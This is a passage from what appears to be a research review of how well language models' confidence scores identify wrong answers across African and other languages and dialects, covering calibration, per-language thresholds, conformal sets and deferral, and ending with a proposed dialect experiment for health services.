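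The difficulty score is also a weak guide outside English. Across AfriMMLU questions, accuracy in English and in the African languages had a correlation of 0.35. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) estimated the difficulty of translated questions separately in each language from the answers of more than 100 models. Difficulty rankings in two languages had an average correlation of about 0.5. On a mathematics test, the correlation was 0.67 between English and Spanish but 0.29 between French and Swahili. A score based on answers in each African language would be more relevant, but it would be very noisy if most models answer barely above chance in that language.

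The multiple-choice format also complicates the comparison, because some right answers are lucky guesses. Suppose a model either knows an answer or guesses blindly among four options, and its confidence perfectly separates the answers it knows from its guesses. A model that gets 69% of the questions right would know 59% of the answers and guess another 10% correctly, for an AUROC of 0.93. A model that gets 35% right would know 13% and guess 22% correctly, for an AUROC of 0.69. The gap is 0.24, slightly larger than the one Grimbly measured, although the confidence signal is equally good in both cases.

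This calculation shows that harder questions alone could produce a gap of this size. It doesn't establish that lucky guesses cause the gap, because real models don't divide so neatly into knowing and guessing. Guessing can't explain every failure of the confidence signal on hard questions, though. She and colleagues also tested five models of 229 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters on the ten-option specialist questions. The models got 31% to 58% right, far above the 10% expected from guessing, but the AUROC of their stated confidence was only 0.41 to 0.61. Tests with written answers, where a lucky guess is much less likely, would help to settle the matter for African languages.

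### How many questions could a model answer?

For someone running a service, the practical cost is the same whichever cause is responsible. Grimbly measures this cost as **coverage-to-match-risk**, the largest share of questions that a model can answer in a language without exceeding its own English error rate. It answers the questions on which it is most confident and abstains on the rest:

coverage-to-match-risk = the largest coverage at which selective error ≤ English error rate with no abstention

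In the invented example of 100 questions, the English error rate was 20%. In the second language, the error rate would have been 29% if all 100 questions were answered, but it was 20% for the 60 most confident answers, so coverage-to-match-risk was 60%.

On AfriMMLU, a service would answer an average of 7.6% of the questions in the African languages (95% interval 5.1% to 10.4%) and pass the rest to people. The share answered was highest in Swahili, at about 20%, and below 10% in most of the other languages. The target was not strict, since the models got 31% of the English questions wrong.

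If confidence had ranked every right answer above every wrong one, the same models could have answered 50.8% of the questions at the English error rate. A model would give all its right answers, then add wrong ones until it reached that error rate, so its coverage would be its accuracy in the African language divided by its accuracy in English. Low accuracy therefore accounts for the fall from 100% to 50.8%, and imperfect ranking for the further fall to 7.6%.

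Coverage of 50.8% is not an achievable goal, because a perfect ranking would have to distinguish lucky guesses from unlucky ones. A hypothetical model that knows exactly when it is guessing would reach only about 23%, even if it could answer some of the questions it guessed on. That is still three times the measured coverage. Grimbly also chose each threshold after seeing which answers were right. A working service would have to set its threshold in advance and could easily exceed the target error rate.

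The measure is also a poor way to choose between models, because the target is stricter for a model that does well in English. Qwen2.5-32B had an English error rate of 18% and could answer 7% of the African questions, while Llama-3.1-8B had an English error rate of 39% and could answer 12%.

### Why recalibration doesn't help

One might hope to fix the problem by correcting the confidence values in each language. Grimbly tried this with Platt scaling, which fits two numbers, a and b, to questions with known answers and replaces each confidence p with

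f(p) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a · log(p / (1 − p)) − b)), with a > 0

ECE in the African languages fell from 0.43 to about 0.05, but coverage-to-match-risk on the questions held back for testing stayed at 7.5%.

It couldn't have changed, because a is positive and the correction therefore keeps the answers in the same order, as histogram binning did in the invented example. Every answer above a threshold θ before the correction is above f(θ) afterwards, and no other answers are. The service can therefore choose only from the same sets of answers as before, with the same errors in each. The same is true of any correction that preserves the order of the answers, however many labelled questions are used to fit it.

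Recalibration can still warn users that a model is unreliable in a particular language. On AfriMMLU, a well-recalibrated model would report an average confidence of about 35% in the African languages, but that would do little to help users tell which answers are right.

Raising coverage requires a correction that changes the order, which takes more information about each question. She and colleagues tried adjusting confidence on their specialist medical questions for how closely each one resembled the standard exam questions on which confidence worked. Their best correction raised AUROC from 0.506 to 0.507. All the specialist questions looked about equally unfamiliar, so the comparison couldn't identify the ones the model was likely to get wrong.

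### Stated confidence

On AfriMMLU, models' stated confidence percentages were even less reliable than their token probabilities in the African languages. ECE in these languages was 0.56 for stated confidence and 0.43 for token probability, compared with 0.23 for both in English. The AUROC of stated confidence was 0.54 in the African languages, close to chance, and 0.71 in English.

Part of the difference could come from the models changing their answers between Grimbly's two prompts, since they chose the same option only 73% of the time in the African languages. But even on questions where the answers agreed, stated confidence was worse calibrated. The extra error appeared in six of the seven models on AfriMMLU and was very small on AfriXNLI, so it may depend on the task.

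Measuring how often a model repeats its answer to the same question (self-consistency) didn't solve the problem. It behaved much like token probability, and raising the number of samples from 10 to 40 increased its AUROC in the African languages by at most 0.024. In the three models tested with both numbers of samples, its coverage-to-match-risk was zero, meaning that even the answers on which the samples agreed most were wrong more often than the models' English answers.

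### Larger models and translation into English

The AUROC gap between English and the African languages was wider in larger models. From the smallest Qwen2.5 model (1.5 billion parameters) to the largest (32 billion), accuracy rose from 55% to 82% in English but only from 30% to 39% in the African languages. AUROC rose with accuracy along roughly the same curve in all the languages, so it rose more in English. The gap was 0.24 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.26 for the largest, which Grimbly ran at reduced numerical precision.

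A more accurate model doesn't always discriminate better, despite what the shared curve might suggest. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, compared four models on English trivia questions. The most accurate, Gemma-2, had the lowest AUROC (0.76), and the least accurate, a Llama-3 model without instruction training, had the highest (0.85). Four models are too few to establish a general pattern.

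Commercial models lose much less accuracy in African languages than open models do. *Afri-MCQA* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 11 percentage points on one of Grimbly's two tests and 13 on the other, while the seven open models lost 34 on AfriMMLU and 37 on AfriXNLI. If the shared curve extended to Gemini, its confidence would rank answers considerably better than the open models' confidence does, but Grimbly tested no commercial models.

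Translating the questions into English tests more directly how much of the problem comes from reading them. In the eight models below 32 billion parameters, machine translation raised accuracy by 9 percentage points and AUROC by 0.06. For questions of equal difficulty in English, the AUROC gap shrank by about a quarter, from 0.18 to 0.14. The gap on all questions was also about half as large in elementary mathematics, where most answer options are numbers and there is less African-language text to read. Reading difficulty therefore explains at least part of the gap. It may explain more than a quarter, because Grimbly used a small translation model, and any translation errors would have made the English versions harder than the originals.

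## What happens when one confidence threshold serves every language?

Many applications act on a model's answer when its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise defer to a person. Developers often build these applications on a decision model, which returns a probability for each of a fixed set of options. The options might be the tasks a voice assistant can perform, or "routine" and "urgent" for messages to a health service.

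English test data is the easiest to get, so a developer may use it to set the threshold for every language. In another language, that threshold may let more wrong answers through, as in the invented example of 100 questions. It may also defer right answers, so speakers of that language get less automatic service or wait longer for a person.

### More wrong answers get through

*Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* tested 25 open decision models of 26 to 57 billion parameters in English and 13 other languages. It compared each language with English on the same items, which ranged from exam questions to voice assistant requests. Accuracy was on average 3.5 percentage points lower outside English, but confidence was only 1.8 points lower. In English, confidence was 0.4 points above accuracy, so most of the overconfidence was specific to the other languages.

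For each model, the researchers chose the lowest threshold at which 95% of the accepted English answers were right. At that threshold, coverage in English was about 85%. The table shows the results of using the same threshold in other languages. The last column shows the coverage that remained when each language had its own threshold for 95% accuracy.

| Language | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in confidence (points) | Accuracy of accepted answers, English threshold | Coverage, own threshold |
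|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil | −7.8 | −5.0 | 90.0% | 60% |
| Swahili | −7.3 | −3.9 | 90.6% | 62% |
| Thai | −5.0 | −2.4 | 91.8% | 67% |
| Hindi | −4.8 | −2.9 | 91.3% | 71% |
| Arabic | −4.1 | −1.8 | 92.4% | 72% |
| German | −1.7 | −0.9 | 93.6% | 80% |
| Mean of all 13 | −3.5 | −1.8 | 92.6% | 73% |

A separate threshold for Tamil brings the error rate back to 5%, but it leaves 40% of the items for a person to review, compared with about 15% in English. The difference is due partly to lower accuracy in Tamil and partly to confidence scores that separate correct from incorrect answers less well, with an AUROC of 0.853 in Tamil and 0.895 in English on the same items.

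Setting a threshold for a language also requires labelled items in that language. Accepted answers were 93.7% accurate on average with 50 labelled items, 94.7% with 200 and 94.9% with 500.

The averages also combine tasks with very different results. On reasoning tasks, confidence fell as much as accuracy. On subject-knowledge questions in Tamil, confidence rose by 8.4 points relative to accuracy, three times the Tamil average. The study did not test questions to a health service, but these are probably closer to subject-knowledge questions.

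### Machine-translated tests understate the loss

These figures are probably too low, because a language model had translated 21% of the non-English items. Compared with English, accuracy was 4.1 points lower on human translations and originals but only 0.6 points lower on the language model's translations.

The two groups contained different tasks and languages, so the researchers also had all 25 models answer the same items in English, in a human translation and in a language model's translation. The items came from Belebele and from XNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy was higher on the language model's translation than on the human one in all 23 combinations of test and language, though the difference was statistically clear in only 12. On Belebele in Tamil, accuracy was 15.3 points below English with the human translation and 6.2 points below with the language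 model's.

The researchers suggest that a language model's translation is easier for other models because it stays closer to the English wording. Mistakes in the human translations could have the same effect, and the comparison covers only two tests and one translating model. But if their explanation is right, a threshold that appears safe on a test machine-translated from English may not be safe for text that people write themselves.

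### Thresholds and conformal sets on commercial models

Šuppa and Kopčan (2026), in *XDecideBench*, found a larger rise in errors on XNLI. They tested mainly commercial decision models and set each threshold to give a 5% error rate on 250 English items. Six models accepted enough answers to assess. On new English items, 2.3% to 5.1% of their accepted answers were wrong. In German and French the figure was 7.8% to 12.4%, so the problem isn't confined to low-resource languages. The average for Hindi, Swahili, Thai and Urdu ranged from 9.9% to 22.4%.

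They also tested **conformal sets**. A conformal set is a list of options that should contain the right answer a chosen share of the time, such as 90%. When the model is unsure, the list gets longer. To decide which options to include, a developer takes n questions with known answers and gives each one a score:

sᵢ = 1 − (probability the model gave to the right answer to question i)

The cut-off q is the score in position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up, when the scores are sorted from smallest to largest. With 99 labelled questions, for example, q is the 90th smallest score. For a new question, the set contains every option whose probability is at least 1 − q. If q is 0.85, that minimum is 0.15, so a model that gives two options 0.5 and 0.4 would return both. An application can act when the set contains one option and defer otherwise.

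As with Geifman and El-Yaniv's thresholds, the guarantee does not carry over to another language. When the cut-off was set on English XNLI items, the six models' sets contained the right answer 90% to 92% of the time in English, 80% to 83% in German, Spanish, French, Russian and Chinese, and 65% to 76% in Hindi, Swahili, Thai and Urdu. The sets still contained about one option on average, so their size gave almost no warning of the drop. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna did better in the last four languages, where its sets contained the right answer 85% of the time and averaged 1.67 options, up from 1.46 in English.

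Using labelled data from several languages to set a single cut-off doesn't solve the problem. *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (Vangala, 2026) tested this with small text classifiers for African languages. The classifiers' sets of possible answers met the 90% target on average but contained the right answer only 77.5% of the time in Somali. Setting a separate cut-off for each language, with 100 or 200 labelled texts, brought the rate to about 90% in every language. With these separate cut-offs, people had to review under 8% of news articles in Nigerian Pidgin, but 43% of those in Somali and over 80% of tweets in Amharic and Xitsonga.

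### Right answers that go to a person

In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured the opposite problem. They sent 1,000 requests in each of 51 languages to decision models from OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity. The requests were voice assistant commands from the MASSIVE dataset, and the models had to match each one to one of 59 intents, such as setting an alarm or playing music. The confidence threshold was 0.9.

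One test request was "hey siri what's the time". OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna chose the right intent in English, Swahili ("hey siri saa ngapi") and Javanese ("heh siri jam pira"). Its confidence was 0.98 in English, 0.52 in Swahili and 0.30 in Javanese. An application with a threshold of 0.9 would answer the English speaker at once and pass the other two requests to a person.

To find out how common this is, the researchers took only the requests that a model got right in both English and the other language, and compared how often each version cleared the threshold. The English version cleared it more often in all 50 other languages and for every model. The average gap was 8.6 percentage points for Perplexity's model, 11.2 for OpenAI's and 11.7 for Microsoft's.

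| Percent of requests | OpenAI | Microsoft | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, English | 59 | 75 | 78 |
| Coverage, Swahili | 36 | 41 | 48 |
| Coverage, Javanese | 27 | 47 | 55 |
| Right but deferred, English | 22 | 16 | 13 |
| Right but deferred, Swahili | 32 | 33 | 24 |

The last two rows follow from accuracy, coverage and selective error:

share right but deferred = accuracy − coverage × (1 − selective error)

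In Swahili, OpenAI's model had an accuracy of 66%, and 36% of its answers cleared the threshold. Of the answers that cleared it, 5.8% were wrong (the selective error), so about 32% of all answers were correct but fell below the threshold (0.66 − 0.36 × 0.942). Answers that cleared the threshold were rarely wrong in any language, with a selective error of at most 8.2%.

A calibration test could easily miss this gap in coverage. The expected calibration error of OpenAI's model was within 1.8 points of its English value in every language, while coverage was up to 32 points lower than in English. Lower confidence can be appropriate, since the model got 78% of the English requests right and 64% of the Javanese ones, and a well-calibrated model should therefore be less confident in Javanese. But when Yao and colleagues adjusted every language to the same 75% accuracy, English coverage was still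 6.9 to 9.0 points above the average of the other languages, so lower accuracy explains only part of the gap.

The MASSIVE requests were originally in English, so awkward translations might also lower confidence. To check, the researchers used 622 requests written by native speakers of 16 African languages, along with human translations into English. Among requests that a model got right in both versions, the English translation cleared the threshold 25.0 to 33.4 percentage points more often. Awkward translation into the African languages can't explain this gap, although translators may have made some requests clearer in English. Each language had only 31 to 40 requests, too few to show much about any single language.

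### Separate thresholds for each language

A lower threshold for Javanese would accept more right answers, but also more wrong ones. Yao and colleagues therefore gave each language its own threshold, aiming for 5% errors among the accepted answers. English coverage was still 17.3 to 18.9 percentage points higher than the average of the other languages. Coverage for Microsoft's model, for example, was 81% in English and averaged 63% in the other languages. This comparison resembles Grimbly's coverage-to-match-risk, but with a fixed error target.

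The thresholds were also unreliable. Although each came from 500 labelled requests, about half let through more than 5% errors on new requests. This is expected when a developer aims at exactly 5%, because chance pushes the result above the target about as often as below it. The averages close to 95% in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* can hide the same problem, because high and low results cancel out.

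A developer who needs assurance that errors will stay below 5% has to leave a margin. The researchers tested this with a procedure that starts at a threshold of 0.99 and moves down. It accepts a threshold only if the probability of seeing so few errors would be at most 10% at a true error rate of 5%. For zero errors in n answers, that probability is 0.95ⁿ, which first drops below 10% at n = 45. There must therefore be at least 45 labelled answers with a confidence of 0.99 or more, even if all of them are correct. In a language where the model is rarely that confident, finding 45 takes many labelled requests.

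With 150 labelled requests per language, the procedure found an acceptable threshold in 30% of trials for Microsoft's model and 27% for Perplexity's. With 300, it succeeded in 63% and 55%. For OpenAI's model, it succeeded in only 18% of trials even with 500. A few hundred labelled requests are therefore enough to get close to the target on average, but often too few to guarantee meeting it in a particular language.

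### Translating the requests into English

Having a language model translate each request into English first nearly removed the gap at a threshold of 0.9. On requests that a model got right in both versions, the gap fell to between 0.8 and 1.4 points. For OpenAI's model, coverage in Javanese rose from 27% to 57%, close to the 59% for English. Some translations recovered the original English wording, but the gap shrank by about as much when Yao and colleagues left those out.

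But translation raised coverage more than accuracy. The average accuracy of OpenAI's model outside English rose only from 74% to 76%, and its selective error in Swahili rose from 5.8% to 7.1%. When each language again had its own threshold for 5% errors, English coverage was still 6.7 to 13.7 points higher than the average of the other languages, possibly because the decision model receives only the translation. If the translator misreads a request but produces a clear English sentence, nothing in the text indicates a problem.

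Translating the question and options into the user's language instead did not help. It widened the gap for OpenAI's model from 8.3 to 18.1 points in a smaller test and made no clear difference for the other two models.

### Why the direction depends on the task

Whether errors rise or coverage falls depends partly on the task. Yao and colleagues also tested OpenAI's model on two smaller sets, 150 MASSIVE requests and 300 XNLI sentence pairs per language, using the same threshold of 0.9.

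| Task and language | Accuracy | Coverage | Selective error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent recognition, English | 83% | 60% | 1% |
| Intent recognition, Swahili | 68% | 29% | 0% |
| Intent recognition, Urdu | 76% | 46% | 1% |
| Inference, English | 82% | 68% | 11% |
| Inference, Swahili | 65% | 56% | 28% |
| Inference, Urdu | 64% | 47% | 29% |

The model was almost equally accurate in Swahili on intent recognition and inference, but its confidence was misleading in different ways that could not be predicted from accuracy alone. On intent recognition, it had low confidence in every wrong answer but also in many right ones. On inference, it had high confidence in many wrong answers.

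Šuppa and Kopčan found a similar contrast when they applied thresholds set for a 5% error rate in English to other languages. For Microsoft's model, the error rate among accepted inference answers rose from 2.3% in English to 17.4% in Hindi, Swahili, Thai and Urdu. On intent recognition, it rose only from 3.7% to 5.2%, while coverage (the share of answers accepted) fell from 81% to 62%. For Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI, 46.8% of English intent decisions passed the threshold, but only 10.8% of Swahili ones did. The pattern has exceptions, as coverage also fell on inference, and the error rate of Kev-4B, a small model, rose on both tasks.

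The number of options may be part of the explanation. A request with unfamiliar words could fit several of the 59 intents, which would spread the probability and lower the model's confidence. An inference item has only three options, and the answer can depend on one small word, such as a negation. A model that misses that word may still have high confidence in its answer. None of the studies tested this explanation.

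Translation errors may also contribute. XNLI's labels were set for the English sentences, so if a translation changes how two sentences relate, a correct answer is marked wrong. In the comparison described above, replacing the human Arabic version of XNLI with a machine translation raised accuracy from 78.2% to 87.9% and cut overconfidence from 5.8 points to 0.6. Šuppa and Kopčan acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the task from that of translation with their data.

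A health service could face both problems. Sorting messages by topic resembles intent recognition, while judging whether a medicine is safe for a particular patient is closer to inference. These are only analogies, because neither study used health messages.

### Deferring to a larger model

Some systems defer to a larger, more expensive model instead of a person. Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, tested this in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu with pairs of small open models. In each pair, the smaller model (1 to 1.7 billion parameters) passed the half of the questions it was least confident about to the larger one (3 to 4 billion).

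Because all four languages shared one ranking, the larger model received a greater share of the questions in some languages than in others. The gap between the highest and lowest share ranged from 3 to 30 percentage points across nine combinations of task and model family. English had the lowest share in five of them, which was a disadvantage because the larger model was more accurate. Setting the same quota for every language removed the gap and had no clear effect on overall accuracy in seven of the nine combinations. The equal quota raised English accuracy by an average of 1.35 points and lowered accuracy in the other languages by 0.26 to 0.56 points.

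Sending low-confidence questions to a larger model helps only if low confidence identifies errors that the larger model would correct. The average AUROC for identifying these errors was 0.71 on topic classification, 0.61 on reading comprehension and 0.51 on exam questions, where confidence was no better than chance. Even among the fifth of exam answers with the highest confidence, 63% to 86% were wrong.

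### A good English model can be a poor choice

Developers often choose a decision model from rankings based on English tests. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* compared the accuracy of 25 such models in English and Tamil. The eight built on Alibaba's Qwen3.8 lost 13.6 to 17.8 points in Tamil, while the other 17 lost 2.9 to 5.7. Qwen3.8 had the same weakness before any decision training. When the researchers trained it on 24,000 English items, it lost 19.6 points. Replacing 8,000 of those items with Tamil ones reduced the loss to 11.9 points, still far more than the 3.9 points Google's Gemma 4 lost without decision training.

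Šuppa and Kopčan found that Microsoft's model ranked first among those they tested on English reading comprehension but seventh in Burmese. On one Burmese question, it was confident in a wrong answer. Across their tests that used the same items in several languages, another model clearly outperformed the one that was best in English in 56 of 232 combinations of test and language.

### What to measure in each language

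The most useful figures for a deployer are each language's coverage and selective error at the threshold in use. Neither figure is enough alone. A small open model that Yao and colleagues tested accepted 71% to 83% of the inference items in every language, but up to 34% of the accepted answers were wrong. The share of answers that were right but deferred shows whether low coverage reflects errors or unnecessary caution.

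Measuring these requires labels for both accepted and deferred answers. If a person handles the deferred requests, their decisions can serve as labels, as long as the system also stores the model's answer. Speakers of the language need to check a random sample of the accepted answers. Small samples can be misleading. OpenAI's model made no errors in the 44 Swahili intent requests it accepted in the smaller test, but the true error rate could still be as high as 6.6% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval). The test items should also be written by speakers of the language, since machine translations may be easier for the model.

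Coverage also determines how many staff each language needs. At the coverage shown in the table of 1,000-request results, OpenAI's model would leave staff to handle 410 of every 1,000 English requests and 640 Swahili ones. A service with too few Swahili-speaking staff could lower the Swahili threshold to shorten the queue, but it would first need to measure selective error at the new threshold.

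## Do models notice when they are given a dialect they handle badly?

Separate thresholds for each language work only if the software can tell which language a message is in. A message in Moroccan Arabic or African American English shares its script and many of its words with the standard variety, so a language detector may label it just "Arabic" or "English". The service would then apply a threshold chosen on standard text to a variety the model may know less well.

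A model could also misunderstand a dialect when all the words are familiar. Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025) give negation as an example in *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*. In African American English, two negatives often express a single negation, so "I ain't had no fever" means that the speaker has not had a fever. A model that let the negatives cancel out would conclude the opposite, with no unfamiliar word to signal the mistake. They raise this as a possible error for both models and people, but do not show a model making it.

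### Accuracy in Arabic dialects

Most dialect studies measure only accuracy. For *DialectalArabicMMLU* (2025), Altakrori, Habash and colleagues had native or near-native speakers translate 3,135 multiple-choice questions into five Arabic dialects, then tested 19 open models of 1 to 13 billion parameters. Accuracy averaged 62.8% in English, 51.9% in Modern Standard Arabic (the formal written variety) and 47.7% in the dialects.

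The researchers also asked the models to choose the variety each question was written in from six options. Random guessing would be right 16.7% of the time. In the table, vocabulary overlap is the number of distinct words found in both the dialect and the standard version, divided by the number found in either.

| Variety | Vocabulary overlap with standard Arabic | Questions answered correctly | Variety identified correctly |
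|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Arabic | – | 51.9% | 60.2% |
| Emirati | 0.61 | 49.8% | 5.8% |
| Egyptian | 0.59 | 48.9% | 37.3% |
| Saudi | 0.70 | 48.2% | 8.2% |
| Syrian | 0.51 | 46.6% | 15.4% |
| Moroccan | 0.41 | 45.0% | 25.2% |

Moroccan Arabic has the least overlap with standard Arabic and the lowest accuracy. The models rarely identified Emirati and Saudi, the two dialects closest to the standard. The 60.2% identification rate for standard Arabic probably reflects a tendency to choose that option as much as real recognition. One Cohere model identified 87% of the standard Arabic questions but only 0.5% of the Emirati ones.

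The dialect questions did contain clues to their dialect. CAMeL Tools, a program with a dialect classifier, identified the dialect in 52% of them after the researchers grouped its labels by region, while the models averaged 18%.

The accuracy gap between standard Arabic and its dialects was almost as wide in a larger model. The 8-billion-parameter version of Jais 2, a family of Arabic and English models, got 55.3% of the dialect questions right, 3.7 points below its score in standard Arabic. The 70-billion-parameter version got 67.2%, 3.5 points below. Everyday messages in dialect may be harder than these questions, which are academic and contain many technical terms that the dialects share with standard Arabic.

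### Dialect losses and unstable answers

Pan and colleagues used software to rewrite English test questions in the grammar of six dialects. On a broad set of exam questions, GPT-4o-mini got 71.5% right in standard American English, 69.2% in African American English, 68.8% in Indian English and 68.7% in Singaporean English. The losses may be larger on text that dialect speakers write themselves, since the researchers cite other work that found bigger drops on text written by speakers of African American English.

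Three grammatical features each accounted for at least 45% of the loss on the questions where they applied. One was "it" used to mean "there", as in "It's some medicine in the cupboard". The loss is consistent with models mistakenly treating this "it" as a pronoun that refers to something, but accuracy alone can't confirm the cause.

Pan and colleagues also report larger losses among questions a model had answered correctly in standard English. GPT-4o-mini got 7.7% of these wrong in African American English and 11.2% wrong in Singaporean English. Such figures can exaggerate the effect of dialect, because a model that is unsure of an answer may change it after any rewording, and changing a correct answer makes it wrong.

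In *Some Dialects Are More Equal Than Others*, Eida, Dolan and colleagues (2026) switched single grammatical features in Arabic test questions between the prestigious dialect of Cairo and Sa'idi, Egypt's second most spoken dialect. Changing the Cairene feature to the Sa'idi one made 30% of the right answers from a small model, NileChat-4B, wrong. The reverse change made 28% wrong, and the model's overall accuracy differed by only 0.6 points between the two versions. Replacing the Cairene feature with a meaningless form made 32% of the right answers wrong. Most of the changes therefore came from unstable answers rather than from a particular difficulty with Sa'idi.

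The models still did slightly worse in dialect. When the researchers changed two or more features at once, the three models lost 0.8 to 3.9 points in Sa'idi across three sets of questions, though not all of these losses were statistically significant.

A model should have low confidence in an answer that changes when a single grammatical feature changes. Eida and colleagues did not measure confidence, so it is unknown whether these models had low confidence in such answers.

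### Signs that a model registers the dialect

Other tests indicate that models process dialect differently from standard text. Eida and colleagues compared the probabilities that five models gave to versions of the same sentence with a Cairene feature, a Sa'idi feature or a meaningless form. Four models gave the Cairene version the highest probability about 80% of the time, and Llama-3.1-8B did so about half the time. When the Cairene version ranked first, the Sa'idi version usually ranked above the meaningless one. The models had evidently learned that Sa'idi forms are possible in Arabic but less expected than Cairene ones.

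Software could use a low text probability as a warning that the input is unusual. Pan and colleagues found that, of the dialects they tested, Singaporean English had the lowest probability under a separate language model and the largest accuracy losses overall. But in the Egyptian study, the strength of a model's preference for Cairene poorly predicted how much accuracy it lost. The probability of a question's text is also different from the probability that the answer is right, so a model may assign a low probability to the wording of an easy question and still answer it correctly.

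*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested how six open models of 14 to 70 billion parameters continued tweets. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room". This shows how a model can shift to standard English without any sign that it found the user's wording unusual. It is not evidence that the models misread the tweet, because the two continuations mean the same thing.

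The models also gave different sentiment labels to the dialect and standard versions of the same tweet in 15% to 53% of pairs. Some of these differences may have arisen because another language model wrote the standard versions.

Models seem to treat dialect as more than misspelling. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) compared the traits that models associated with dialect with those they associated with standard German containing artificial errors. The bias was stronger against dialect for every trait except "friendly".

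*DialectLLM* (2026) reports that even Claude Opus 4.1, a leading model in 2025, struggled to identify English dialects, and argues that a model that can't identify a user's dialect can't reliably understand the request. The Arabic results support that argument only weakly. Across the 19 models that Altakrori and colleagues tested, the correlation between how well models identified dialects and how well they answered questions in them was 0.43, which was not statistically significant. Naming the dialect in the prompt lowered accuracy by about 2 points on average, and by about 10 points for Gemma 3 12B, the model that identified dialects best. Knowing which dialect a message is in may therefore do little to help a model answer it or recognize which of its answers are wrong.

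### The Indian English counterexample

The clearest result on confidence goes against the expectation that models are worse calibrated on dialect. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) tested TypeSafe's decision model Jev and 19 general-purpose language models on 18 labelling tasks, one of which used 266 items of Indian English. The researchers had predicted in a registered plan that Jev would be worse calibrated on this task than on similar ones.

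Jev's ECE was 0.063 on the Indian English task, compared with a median of 0.157 on seven other short-text tasks. It labelled 71% of the Indian English items correctly, and 92% of those it labelled with a confidence of at least 0.9. The 19 language models, which stated their confidence as a number, had ECEs of 0.265 to 0.712.

But the task was to label features of Indian English grammar, not to understand requests written in Indian English. A model could recognise a grammatical feature and still misread what the writer wanted, or understand the request without recognising the feature.

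The study also had no matching items in standard English. The other seven tasks covered subjects such as emotion, humour and political ideology, so the comparison mixes the effect of dialect with the effect of the task. Task effects can be large, as shown by Jev's ECE of 0.538 on a test of empathy in online conversations.

Low accuracy explains part of the language models' poor calibration, since they labelled only 22% to 46% of the Indian English items correctly. But low accuracy doesn't always raise ECE. Verdict, a small open decision model, labelled 1.9% of the items correctly and had an ECE of only 0.086.

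Ibrahim and Zaki acknowledge that one test on one dialect can't establish that a model treats dialect speakers fairly. The result does show that poor calibration on dialect text is not inevitable.

### Indonesian regional languages and matched tweets

Jev gave a similar result on regional languages of Indonesia. These are separate languages, not dialects of Indonesian, but they pose a related problem because most of their speakers also use a much better-covered national language. *Does System One Transfer?* (2026) compared Jev's confidence on regional and Indonesian texts in three datasets. ECE was lower on the regional texts in two of them and not significantly different in the third. It was 3.6 percentage points lower in one of the sentiment datasets. Jev's confidence fell roughly as much as its accuracy did.

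The study also reports that confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well on regional texts. It used the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC), which is the average selective error over all levels of coverage:

AURC = average of selective error(c) as coverage c goes from 0 to 1

AURC, for which lower is better, rose on the regional texts in all three datasets, by 0.058 in the sentiment dataset. At a typical level of coverage, more of the answers an operator accepts would therefore be wrong. But AURC also depends on accuracy. If confidence ranks the answers at random, AURC equals the overall error rate, so it rises when a model makes more errors even if the ranking is no worse. The increase alone can't show how much of the problem comes from a weaker confidence signal.

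*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) used matched tweets in African American and standard English and recorded token probabilities. When models rated each tweet separately, their confidence was mostly similar for the two versions. But they were rating the writer's personal traits, which have no right answer in this test, so similar confidence can't show whether the models were equally well calibrated for both dialects.

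### Confidence when the wording changes

Studies of rewording offer indirect evidence about dialect. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) tested ten ways of measuring confidence on 11 models and four sets of English questions. They worded the instruction in ten ways, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question", and compared confidence when the answer kept the same meaning. Confidence was steady across wordings. On the two question sets with the fullest reported results, its standard deviation averaged 0.01 to 0.11, depending on the method.

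They also sampled ten answers to each question and checked whether confidence changed when the meaning of the answer did. Most methods responded very little. Verbalised confidence differed only about 0.03 to 0.07 more between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning. For P(True), the model's own estimate of the probability that its answer is correct, this gap was larger, at 0.18 and 0.25.

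This could be a problem with dialect, because a model's stated confidence might hardly change when a misread word leads it from a right answer to a wrong one. But Xia and colleagues did not reword the questions or test any dialect, and an unfamiliar dialect might lower confidence even if a new instruction does not. They also left out self-consistency, which could detect some unstable answers.

### The missing experiment

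There is very little direct evidence. None of these studies asked questions with known answers in both a dialect and its standard variety and reported the model's confidence in each answer, and none tested whether models abstain more often in dialect. We therefore do not know whether models generally notice when a dialect makes their answers less reliable.

To test this, researchers could ask a model the same questions in the standard variety and in the dialect, with dialect speakers writing or checking the dialect version. They would record the model's answer, token probability and verbalised confidence for each question, and separately give it the option to abstain. They could then compare calibration and discrimination between the two varieties, and measure the error rate in dialect at a confidence threshold chosen on standard text.

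The most informative questions would be those a model gets right in the standard variety but wrong in dialect. If the model's confidence drops sharply on these, a confidence threshold could catch many of the new errors. Answers can also change after an ordinary rewording, so an experiment would need a reworded standard version of each question for comparison.

Much of this would take little work for Arabic. Altakrori and colleagues already have matched questions in five dialects, including questions on clinical knowledge, nutrition and virology. Their software chose each answer by comparing the probabilities of the options, but they reported only accuracy. Rerunning the test and saving those probabilities would give the first part of the answer.

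A further test should use real messages. De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026) note in *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* that most evaluations of that dialect use artificial text or text without its context. They instead used 100 segments from recorded conversations to test how well models identified dialect features and continued the conversation. They did not test how confident the models were. The equivalent for a health service would be to test models on a sample of patients' own messages and have clinicians who speak the dialect judge the replies.

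## Can a model tell when local disease patterns differ from those in its training data?

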